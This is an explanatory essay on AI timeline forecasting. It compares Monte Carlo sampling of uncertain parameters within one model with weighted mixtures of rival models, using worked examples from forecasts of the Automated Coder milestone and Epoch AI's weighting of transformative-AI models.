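# Parameter uncertainty within one AI timeline model and mixtures of rival models

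## What an AI timeline model contains and what can be uncertain in it

An AI timeline model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about the causes of AI progress into an arrival date, the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. The usual causes are computing power, research labour and better algorithms. Forecasters seldom trust a single date, so they report a probability distribution over dates. They can build one in two ways. Monte Carlo sampling repeatedly draws random values for all the uncertain numbers in one model, runs the model on each draw and collects the dates. A mixture averages the date distributions of several models, date by date, with weights that sum to one.

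A forecast can use both sampling and mixing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulated the automation of programming separately with three methods and then combined the results in a weighted mixture. Both operations produce a curve over calendar years, and a reader can't tell from the curve alone which one produced it. This raises three questions: when do sampling and mixing give different answers, what does each do to the tails (the very early and very late dates), and should a forecaster treat a disputed assumption as an uncertain number inside one model or as grounds for a separate model? The answers depend on what a timeline model contains.

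### From inputs to a date

A model with only three numbers shows the principle. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use it to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. Their test is whether the company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one. If it doubles at a constant pace, the arrival date is

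$$T = t_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

where $t_0$ is today, $U_0$ is present uplift, $d$ is the doubling time and $U_{AC}$ is the uplift at which an AI counts as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and from August 2026 it leads to May 2028.

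None of the three numbers is known precisely, and changing one of them moves the predicted date even though the equation stays the same. Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo thinks 1.04 is roughly the lowest believable figure for present uplift, and with that value and his other two guesses the formula gives spring 2030.

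Larger models include the causes of the trend. They often use an intermediate quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows 2.6-fold in a year and algorithms become five times as efficient, effective compute grows 13-fold. The AI Futures Project points out that effective compute has to be defined using a capability metric, because the saving from a better algorithm is how much less training compute it needs to reach the same capability.

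One such metric is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR's initial figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The AI Futures Model, the group's main model, originally used time horizons to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's series measures benchmark performance and greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks that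 AI can handle.

The whole chain from inputs to date fits into two equations in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. Write $A$ for the efficiency of AI software, $C$ for compute, $L$ for human research labour and $f$ for the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CA - \log E)\big)$$

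where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Software improves faster with more labour and more compute, while a higher $\beta$ means that further improvements become harder to find. Humans work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so at $f = 0.5$ the same staff puts twice as much labour into each remaining task. Better software raises effective compute, which raises $f$, which speeds up software progress again. Kwa sets paths for $L$ and $C$, runs the equations forward from January 2026 and records when $f$ passes 99%.

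This model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa calls his values "basically educated guesses" and gives them ranges. He puts $\beta$ between 0.3 and 1, and the share of tasks already automatable in January 2026 between a quarter and a half. The range for $v$ implies that effective compute must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%. The median result is 2032.

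### Reading a distribution over dates

When the inputs are uncertain, so is the arrival date $T$. The cumulative probability curve, $F(t) = P(T \le t)$, gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each date $t$, so it never falls as $t$ increases. The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates at which it reaches 10% and 90%. For example, Halstead's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder reaches 60% at January 2030 and 80% at January 2035, so he gave a 20% probability to arrival between those dates.

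Lifland and colleagues published three such forecasts side by side:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are within 26 months of one another, but the 90th percentiles are forty years apart, so most of the disagreement is about the late tail, which a median doesn't show. All three distributions are also skewed toward later dates. Lifland's median, for example, is 31 months after his 10th percentile, while his 90th percentile is almost 41 years after his median. When the expected date is close, arrival can be only a little earlier than expected, but it can be later by any amount.

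A forecast may need to give some probability to the milestone never arriving, because research could stall for good or the modelled process might never reach the milestone. In Kwa's equations, for example, the fraction $f$ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a milestone of 100% automation would never arrive, whatever the parameter values. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so full automation comes at a finite level of capability. If a forecaster gives 15% to "never", the cumulative curve levels off at 85%. The median still exists, although the 90th percentile does not. The average arrival date is infinite, so percentiles are a safer summary.

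A date also means little until the milestone is specified. The blogger TheZvi complains in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that people who compare "timelines" are often talking about different things. A model can give quite different distributions for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is a later milestone. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI for which a company would give up even the best human researchers in the world.

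### Structure, parameters and chance

*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) splits a model $M$ into two parts, $M = (S, \theta)$. The structure $S$ consists of the equations and causal assumptions. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that those equations need, and their meaning "is specific to a given choice of S".

The uplift forecast shows why that last condition matters. In the three-number version, $S$ is the assumption that uplift minus one doubles at a constant pace, so the doubling time is 5 months all the way to the Automated Coder. In the full AI Futures Model, the doubling time shrinks as the milestone nears, so 5 months is only the present value. The full model also calculates the uplift required for an Automated Coder, which is 32 in the median case, instead of taking it as an input. A forecaster who switches from one structure to the other therefore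 cannot reuse the old $\theta$ unchanged.

Draper complained that statisticians routinely report uncertainty about $\theta$ once they have chosen a structure, but report uncertainty about $S$ much less often. They search the data for a single best structure, $S^*$, and then proceed as if they knew it was correct, which amounts to putting all of $p(S)$ on $S^*$. The resulting range is usually too narrow.

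For evidence he turned to a simulation study by Adams, who tried 114 strategies for building a regression model on artificial data in which the outcome had no relation to the predictors. A valid significance test would have given an average p-value of 0.5. Every strategy that selected variables by either of two standard automatic methods averaged below 0.01, and the most opportunistic strategies averaged well below 0.001, because searching for a model made noise look significant. This applies only partly to AI timelines, whose modelers choose equations more by argument than by fitting many candidates to one data set. But in both fields, treating the chosen equations as known leaves out the uncertainty about that choice.

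*A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987) had addressed this concern before the 1995 paper. This RAND note, drawn from a proposal to the US National Science Foundation, proposed a research programme for carrying the uncertainty of the modelling step through to the final inference or decision, mainly by Bayesian methods. The aim was to improve judgements of how much to hedge.

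AI forecasters have often handled uncertainty about model structure outside the model. Lifland moves his model's dates later for "unknown model limitations and mistakes", among other reasons. Halstead thought his model's figures of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, so he cut them by hand to the 60% and 80% mentioned above. Such corrections are sensible, but they are hard for anyone else to check because no equation or explicit weight determines their size.

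No forecaster can treat $S$ completely, and any forecaster must give zero probability to nearly every conceivable structure. Draper gives the example of a sequence of ten yes-or-no observations. The set of all probability models for it has more than 1,000 dimensions, and the textbook assumption of independent trials with one fixed probability reduces these to one. Draper advised starting from one structure and expanding it in the directions that context makes plausible.

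The division between $S$ and $\theta$ is not unique, since one can often write the same model in more than one way, as Draper acknowledges. For example, the AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. Formally it is a number like any other, but it also determines whether growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. METR reports that changing it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

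Chance is a third source of uncertainty, separate from structure and parameters. Even if the structure and every parameter were known, the date might still vary, because a necessary idea could come to someone in March or in November. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (Dent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the distinction with a coin. Repeated tosses can show whether the coin is fair, but no amount of study can show how the next toss will land. A full account needs $p(S)$ for the structure, $p(\theta \mid S)$ for the parameters and $p(T \mid \theta, S)$ for chance. Neither the uplift formula nor Kwa's pair of equations has a random term, so all the spread in their output comes from uncertainty about $\theta$.

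Outside inputs can also be uncertain, which Draper, writing about oil-price forecasts, called scenario uncertainty. The AI Futures Project removes much of this uncertainty by making its August forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Dent and colleagues warn that readers easily mistake a range stated under strong assumptions for an unconditional one, and Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 could be misread in this way.

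In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Even in the most aggressive of their August distributions, a speed-up that large by then had a probability of less than 4%. The team members all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, though TheZvi still puts the chance somewhat under 50%. The team looked for the mistake in both the parameter values and the equations, and reached no firm conclusion. The surprise could have come from a poor $\theta$, a wrong $S$, an error in METR's estimate, or an unlikely outcome of the kind that should occasionally occur even when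 a model is sound.

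## Sampling uncertain inputs through one model

In Monte Carlo sampling, the forecaster keeps one structure $S$ and lets the parameters $\theta$ vary. The procedure is the same for two parameters as for 33:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain parameter.
2. Specify which parameters tend to be high or low together.
3. Draw one value for every parameter and run the model on the full set.
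4. Record the arrival date, then repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times.

The share of runs in which the milestone has arrived by date $t$ is an estimate of $F(t)$. If a forecaster sorts 10,000 runs by date, the 1,000th gives the 10th percentile and the 5,000th the median. Runs that never reach the milestone go at the end of the list.

Step 1 often relies on judgement because data are scarce. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a model of how much compute transformative AI would need. One input depends on how quickly trained human judges can tell real text from model-generated text. Epoch had no reliable data on this, so it used an internal poll to set a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. It chose a lognormal distribution, in which the quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is always positive and is as likely to exceed twice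 its median as to fall below half of it. These properties suit growth rates and compute requirements, which forecasters tend to get wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount.

Epoch then adjusted the output to reflect that training runs had reached about $10^{25}$ operations without producing transformative AI. Other forecasters can make a similar correction by discarding simulation runs that contradict what has already happened.

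### A model with two inputs

Suppose a milestone needs $G$ more factors of ten of effective compute, and effective compute gains $g$ factors of ten a year. At a constant pace, the milestone arrives in

$$T = \frac{G}{g}$$

years. Let $G$ be lognormal with a median of 6 and an 80% interval from 4 to 9, and let $g$ be lognormal with a median of 1 and an 80% interval from 0.5 to 2. These numbers are illustrative.

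To draw from these distributions, a computer generates two independent numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sets

$$G = 6\,e^{0.316\,z_1}, \qquad g = e^{0.541\,z_2}$$

The constants come from the intervals. On a bell curve, 80% of the probability lies within 1.282 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation of $\ln G$ is $\ln(9/6)/1.282 = 0.316$, and that of $\ln g$ is $\ln 2/1.282 = 0.541$. Four draws might look like this:

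| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $G$ | $g$ | $T$ in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 7.0 | 0.58 | 12.1 |
| −1.2 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 2.13 | 2.9 |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | 5.3 | 0.90 | 5.9 |

This model is simple enough to solve exactly, which gives a check on the sampling. Since $\ln T = \ln G - \ln g$, and $\ln G$ and $\ln g$ are independent and normally distributed, $\ln T$ is also normal. Its variance is the sum of theirs, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.316^2 + 0.541^2} = 0.627$. $T$ is therefore lognormal, with a median of 6 years and an 80% interval of $6\,e^{\pm 1.282 \times 0.627}$, or about 2.7 to 13.4 years.

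Combining the ends of the two input intervals gives a range that is too wide for an 80% interval. The pessimistic ends give $9/0.5 = 18$ years and the optimistic ends give $4/2 = 2$ years. There is a 10% chance that $G$ exceeds 9 and a 10% chance that $g$ is below 0.5, so if the two are independent, there is only a 1% chance of both.

About three-quarters of the variance of $\ln T$ in this model comes from $g$. If the forecaster learned that $g$ was exactly 1, the interval for $T$ would shrink to 4 to 9 years, while learning that $G$ was exactly 6 would leave an interval of 3 to 12 years. Research into the pace of progress would therefore narrow this forecast more than research into the size of the gap.

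Sampling adds error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. With 100 draws of this model, the estimated median would typically be off by about half a year and the estimated 90th percentile by about 1.4 years. With 10,000 draws, those errors fall to about 17 days and seven weeks. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which is the main advantage of random draws over a systematic grid. A grid covering every combination of just three values for each of 33 parameters would take more than five million billion runs.

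### Inputs that move together

Step 2 is easy to skip, but it can change the answer substantially. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $\ln G$ and $\ln g$, the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln T) = 0.316^2 + 0.541^2 - 2\rho\,(0.316)(0.541)$$

To sample with this correlation, the computer replaces $z_2$ in the formula for $g$ with $\rho z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_2$. The median stays at 6 years, while the interval changes:

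| Correlation $\rho$ | 80% interval for $T$ in years |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 to 18.0 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 to 15.7 |
| 0 | 2.7 to 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 to 11.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 to 8.0 |

A positive correlation narrows the interval because a large gap usually comes with fast progress, and their effects partly cancel. Such a correlation could arise if the forecaster is unsure how to measure algorithmic progress. A more generous measure would raise both the yearly gain in effective compute and the amount still needed for the same capability.

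A negative correlation between $G$ and $g$ widens the interval. It could arise if current AI methods lack something essential, since the gap may then be larger than it looks and progress across it slower. Both arguments are reasonable, and a forecaster can't choose between them from the separate distributions of $G$ and $g$. A forecaster who draws the two independently assumes $\rho = 0$, perhaps without realizing it.

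### Thirty-three parameters

The AI Futures Model has no exact solution, so its forecasters have to sample. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the version of December 2025, which simulates a leading AI company's research. Its route to the Automated Coder starts with a target. The model extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons against effective compute until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder, and the effective compute at that point becomes the requirement. (By August 2026 the group had three ways of anchoring it.)

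The share of coding tasks that AI can do then follows an S-shaped curve, which passes through an estimate of today's coding uplift and reaches 100% at the requirement. Human and AI coding labour combine with compute to produce experiments, and experiments improve the software:

$$X = \left(a\,K^{r} + (1-a)\,H^{r}\right)^{1/r}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = Q\,X\,A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $X$ is the rate of experimentation, $K$ is compute for experiments, $H$ is coding labour, $Q$ is research taste (skill at choosing directions and experiments) and $A$ is software efficiency, as in Kwa's model. Both $K$ and $H$ already include diminishing returns. The weight $a$ sets the relative importance of compute and labour. The median estimate of $r$ is about −0.155. Because $r$ is negative, even infinite coding labour would speed up research by only a finite factor. The project's 90% interval for that factor is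 2 to 201. The same feedback loop as in Kwa's equations then runs until effective compute reaches the requirement.

After that, the simulation continues to the Superhuman AI Researcher and on to superintelligence, with improvements in research taste playing a larger part.

The series for the leading project's compute and human workforce come from outside the loop. The forecasters project both with growth that slows in later years, as the AI Futures Project explained in answer to a reader's question about the uncertainty. A run cannot change either series, so however capable the simulated AIs become, they do not design better chips, build more chip factories or bring in more investment. The division of compute among training, experiments and automated coding also stays fixed. The model has no separate series for training data because it implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with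 progress in algorithms.

The project did correlate the parameters that govern how fast AI improves at coding with those that govern how fast it improves at research taste. In 17% of all runs, once AI research is fully automatic, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's speed-up of research take less than about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. The figure is 35% among runs in which a superhuman coder (a milestone defined earlier than the Automated Coder and more demanding) arrives in 2027. The specified correlations account for only part of the difference. Some single parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, so early arrival and fast later progress would tend to go together even if all parameters were drawn independently.

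Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this link was right. He argued that if the milestone comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and progress afterwards could be extremely fast. His doubt is about the joint distribution of the inputs, so choosing each input's range more carefully wouldn't resolve it.

### Bounded ranges

Kwa's model, whose two equations appear in the previous section, is small enough to list its inputs in full. The METR note gives ranges for five of them and single values or paths for three:

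| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, $1/v$ | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of AI research tasks automatable in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share of returns, $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further software gains, $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 |
| Software progress in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
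| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; from 2030 to 2058 yearly growth falls from 2-fold to 1.25-fold |

Kwa draws the uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions, whose probability density rises linearly to a peak, falls linearly and is zero outside the stated range. The modeler's choice of inputs determines which quantities are independent. Kwa draws the total $\alpha+\zeta$ and labour's share of it, so $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are not independent. Since the total varies little, a high $\alpha$ tends to come with a low $\zeta$.

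His second equation also gives a rough value for $G$. If AI can do a fraction $f_0$ of research tasks today, the number of factors of ten of effective compute between today and 99% automation is

$$G = \frac{1}{v\,\ln 10}\left(\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \ln\frac{f_0}{1-f_0}\right)$$

At the middle of his ranges, with $1/v = 2.85$ and $f_0 = 0.375$, this comes to 6.3. The extremes give 3.0 and 10.4. Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year, or 1.11 factors of ten, so at a constant pace it would cover the central gap in 5.7 years, by autumn 2031. Kwa's sampled median is in 2032, less than a year and a half later. The other features of his full model, such as the speed-up from automation and the slower growth of compute after 2029, therefore nearly cancel in the middle of the distribution, and $T = G/g$ approximates the median fairly well.

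Kwa fixed one input at a time and sampled the others to find out which mattered. Only $1/v$ and $\beta$ made much difference. With $\beta$ at 0.9 the median moves to 2034, and $1/v$ has to exceed 3.6 before the median reaches 2036. Labour's share, which sets the weight of labour relative to compute, makes little difference because both grow quickly in his model.

Very late dates generally need a high $1/v$ and a high $\beta$ in the same run, and independent draws seldom produce that combination. Drawing the two independently seems to me the weakest part of Kwa's sampling, because both could be high for the same reason if AI research is harder than it looks. The bounds also mean that no run has a $\beta$ of 1.1 or a year in which the supply of compute stops growing, however many runs Kwa makes.

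### Old equations with new inputs

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is older, so it shows what happened to a sampled forecast when better inputs arrived. Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to automate the whole economy and how AI would speed up its own development along the way. Epoch AI coded the model and presents it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, with a summary of 10,000 samples of its parameters.

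The median arrival year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) across the samples was 2043. The 10th percentile was 2029, the 80th was 2070, and the 90th was 2100 or later. The economy was fully automated before 2100 in 89% of the samples. Epoch also ran an "aggressive" version that used the same equations but changed the distribution for one input, the compute needed to automate all productive tasks with 2022 algorithms. In the standard version, the median compute needed to train AGI was about $10^{36}$ operations.

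A single run with Davidson's preferred settings gave AGI in 2040, about three years before the sampled median. In $T = G/g$, the median of $G$ divided by the median of $g$ is exactly the median of $T$, so a single run with median inputs matches the sampled median. Most models lack this property. When the equations are nonlinear or the inputs are skewed, a run with every parameter at its central value can give a date far from the sampled median, so a forecaster should not report one as the other.

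Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s once its inputs reflect the newer data. This is roughly a decade earlier, with no change to the model's structure. The new medians fall near the 10th and 20th percentiles of the original samples, which were 2029 and 2032, so Davidson's ranges had included this outcome but with a fairly low probability.

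### What more draws cannot add

Every run uses the same equations. Suppose that AI will do so much of the research near the end that the last two factors of ten take half the usual time. With $G = 6$ and $g = 1$, the milestone would then arrive after $4 + 1 = 5$ years. But $T = G/g$ doesn't include this speed-up, so ten million draws from it would only give a more precise estimate of its median of 6 years. Wider distributions for $G$ and $g$ would produce more runs of 5 years, but also more of 7 or 8, which the speed-up doesn't justify.

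The AI Futures Project's earlier model, published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, implicitly assumed that software improvements never become harder to find, and it left out the compute that experiments need. With median parameters and superexponential growth in time horizons, that model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, whereas the project's December 2025 model put it in December 2031.

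The project attributed about two of the five years to a weaker effect from early automation, mainly because it added diminishing returns and changed how it interpolated AI's speed-up of research. It attributed about one year to experiment compute, one to slower projected growth in compute and labour, and one to revised parameter estimates. Most of the shift came from changes to the equations, so further sampling of the old model could not have revealed it. The new model gives only a 9% probability to a superhuman coder before the old model's median date.

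Some missing mechanisms matter less. One reader of Kwa's note extended the model to include bottlenecks, expecting them to be crucial, and found that they delayed the result by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth of compute seemed to matter more. A modeler can learn how much a missing mechanism matters only by changing the equations and running the model again.

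Forecasters can make large corrections by hand when a model's equations are incomplete. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because training data might become a bottleneck. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo added a year to his model's dates and widened the distribution in both directions.

A commenter on Kwa's note who works on the AI Futures Model wrote that Kwa's model seemed "implausibly confident" in 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. Another commenter objected that he seemed to treat removing the time-horizon trend, a large source of uncertainty, as an improvement in itself. Kwa answered that modelers shouldn't artificially widen a model's intervals just because their overall view is more uncertain. He argued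 that a mismatch more likely reflects factors outside the model, and that modelers have to decide whether those factors are worth including.

He is right about the parameters. If a modeler widens the range of $\beta$ to account for a possible halt in chip production, $\beta$ no longer measures how hard software improvements are to find, and new evidence on that question can no longer correct it. But keeping the original range leaves the published distribution just as narrow. Kwa said that he had no well-considered probabilities for his overall view, and that to get them he might need to build additional simple models for cases where AI takes much longer to arrive.

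## Mixing the date distributions of several models

If Kwa built those additional models, each would give its own distribution of dates, and he would need a way to combine them. In a mixture, the probability that the milestone has arrived by date $t$ is the weighted average of the probabilities from the components:

$$F(t) = \sum_k w_k F_k(t), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Here $F_k$ is the cumulative curve of model $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. If one model gives 80% by 2035 and another gives 20%, equal weights give 50%. The formula also works for models that assign some probability to "never". If one of the two assigns 30% to never and the other assigns 0%, the mixture assigns 15%.

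A forecaster can get the same curve by sampling. She picks a model at random, with the weights as probabilities, draws one date from it and repeats. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, about 7,000 of 10,000 dates come from one model and 3,000 from the other. Drawing a date from each model and averaging the two would give a different curve, because many of the averages would fall in the gap between the models, where neither puts much probability.

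### A fast model and a slow model

The model $T = G/g$ from the previous section had a median of 6 years and an 80% interval of 2.7 to 13.4 years. Suppose a rival model assumes that current methods cannot reach the milestone and that researchers must first find a new approach. Let its dates be lognormal with a median of 30 years and an 80% interval of 12 to 75, which are again illustrative numbers. The standard deviation of $\ln T$ in the slow model is then $\ln(75/30)/1.282 = 0.715$, and an equal mixture of the two is

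$$F(t) = \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/6)}{0.627}\right) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/30)}{0.715}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve. At a few dates this gives:

| Years from now | Fast model | Slow model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 20% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6 | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| 12.7 | 88% | 11% | 50% |
| 18 | 96% | 24% | 60% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
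| 55 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The mixture's median is 12.7 years. The average of the two models' medians is 18 years, by which time the mixture has already reached a cumulative probability of 60%. The mixture's mean is the average of the two models' means (7.3 and 38.7 years give 23.0), but its median is generally not the average of their medians, because the median depends on both entire curves.

This median is also sensitive to the weights. Nearly all of the fast model's probability lies before it and little of the slow model's does, so the combined cumulative curve is fairly flat there. Giving the fast model 60% of the weight lowers the median to 10 years, and giving it 40% raises the median to 16.5 years.

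A mixture can have two peaks even when each component has one. This mixture has peaks near 7 and 26 years, with a shallow dip between them, when plotted against the logarithm of the waiting time. On an ordinary calendar axis, the later peak flattens into a long shoulder. If the slow model's 80% interval were 22 to 41 years, both peaks would also appear on the calendar axis, near years 4 and 28, and the median would fall between them at year 19. Planning for the median would then mean planning for a date that is fairly unlikely under both models.

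### Averaging percentiles instead

Forecasters can also average dates at a fixed probability. If $Q_k(p)$ is the date at which model $k$ reaches probability $p$, the combined date is $Q(p) = \sum_k w_k Q_k(p)$. In the example, the two rules give different curves:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 2.7 | 6 | 13.4 |
| Slow model | 12 | 30 | 75 |
| Mixture | 3.5 | 12.7 | 55 |
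| Averaged percentiles | 7.3 | 18 | 44 |

Averaging the percentiles gives an interval 37 years wide, compared with 51 years for the mixture. The choice of rule matters most at the early end. The chance that the milestone has arrived by year 7.3 is 10% with averaged percentiles and 32% with the mixture.

Averaging percentiles suits a forecaster who thinks that both models give distorted versions of the same answer and that the truth probably lies between them. If the forecaster instead thinks that either model could be right, and sees no particular reason to favor a compromise, a mixture is more suitable. Averaging percentiles also works badly when a model allows that the event may never happen. If one model gives "never" a probability above 10%, it has no 90th percentile, and so neither does the average.

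### What a weight claims

The mixture formula follows from the rules of probability if exactly one model on the list is true and $w_k$ is the probability that it is model $k$. The probability of arrival by $t$ is then the probability that model $k$ is true multiplied by the probability of arrival by $t$ if it is, summed over the models. But every timeline model leaves something out, so the probability that any of them is literally true is close to zero, and such probabilities cannot sum to one.

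A more modest reading is that $w_k$ is the probability that model $k$ will turn out to be the best guide among the models on the list. This still commits the forecaster to something definite, because the weights have to change as evidence comes in. Suppose ten years pass in the example and the milestone has not arrived. The fast model gave that outcome a probability of 21% and the slow model gave it 94%. By Bayes' rule, the slow model's weight rises from 50% to

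$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.94}{0.5 \times 0.21 + 0.5 \times 0.94} \approx 82\%$$

A forecaster who would not revise the weights roughly in this way should not have started at 50%.

Epoch AI faced the problem of interpretation in 2023, when it reviewed published forecasts of transformative AI and AGI. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Some were "inside-view" models, which followed the inputs to AI progress in detail, and others were "outside-view" models, which relied on broad historical rates.

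| Model | View | Average weight | Arrival by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | inside | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | outside | 0.28 | 11% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | outside | 0.16 | 8% | after 2100 |
| Insights | outside | 0.03 | 8% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | inside | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| Weighted average | | | 27% | 2089 |

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. The model is itself a mixture, because Cotra weighted several such comparisons, ranging from about $10^{24}$ to $10^{52}$ operations, before converting the compute estimates into dates. Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far and estimates the chance that the next one will succeed. The phase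 transitions model uses the historical frequency of jumps to a faster mode of economic growth. The insights model counts past discoveries and assumes they will continue at a steady rate. The last model estimates when researchers could simulate a whole human brain.

The inside-view models gave earlier dates. Epoch attributed this largely to the outside-view models' heavy late tails, which probably represent futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Epoch fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before averaging, which is presumably why its figure for 2050 is 27% when the published probabilities average 29%.

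Staff disagreed widely about the weights, giving biological anchors anywhere from 0.14 to 0.83. Using the probabilities in the table, the weights of the person who chose 0.83 give a probability of about 41% by 2050, and those of the person who chose 0.14 give 16%. Epoch warned that the choice of combining rule mattered even more. For example, averaging the five medians would give a date after 2100 instead of 2089.

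Epoch justified the linear average by treating each weight as a rough stand-in for the credence that a model's assumptions deserve, though it warned readers not to take this too literally. The models fit this interpretation poorly. Semi-informative priors deliberately leave out most of what people know about AI, so their assumptions don't contradict those of biological anchors, and both could be reasonable at once. Whole brain emulation is a different route to the milestone. If either route could get there, the milestone arrives at the earlier of the two dates. A mixture doesn't calculate that date, but this did little harm because whole brain emulation had a weight of only 3%.

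For five judgement-based forecasts, including a survey of researchers and the forecasting platform Metaculus, Epoch switched to the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If two forecasters give 10% and 50%, their odds are 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%, while a linear average of the probabilities gives 30%. Epoch reasoned that these forecasters had already taken many considerations into account, so the task was to pool their information rather than to choose among rival assumptions. The result had a median of 2045, 44 years earlier than the mixture of models, though the difference comes mainly from the forecasts themselves rather than the averaging method.

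### Three ways to set one requirement

By contrast, the components of the mixture that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 share one simulation of AI research and differ in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The project had previously used only time horizons to set it, an approach in which its forecasters saw two serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite value would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. In METR's note, Kwa had suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined to settle that question, and had suggested that rough estimates of uplift could give much tighter intervals. One commenter on his note doubted that they would.

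The August version added coding uplift and revenue. The part of the model that combines human and AI coding labour has three free quantities:

- the coding uplift today
- the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, which determines whether automation comes gradually or nearly all at once
- the level of capability at which AI alone can do the full range of coding tasks, which is the Automated Coder requirement

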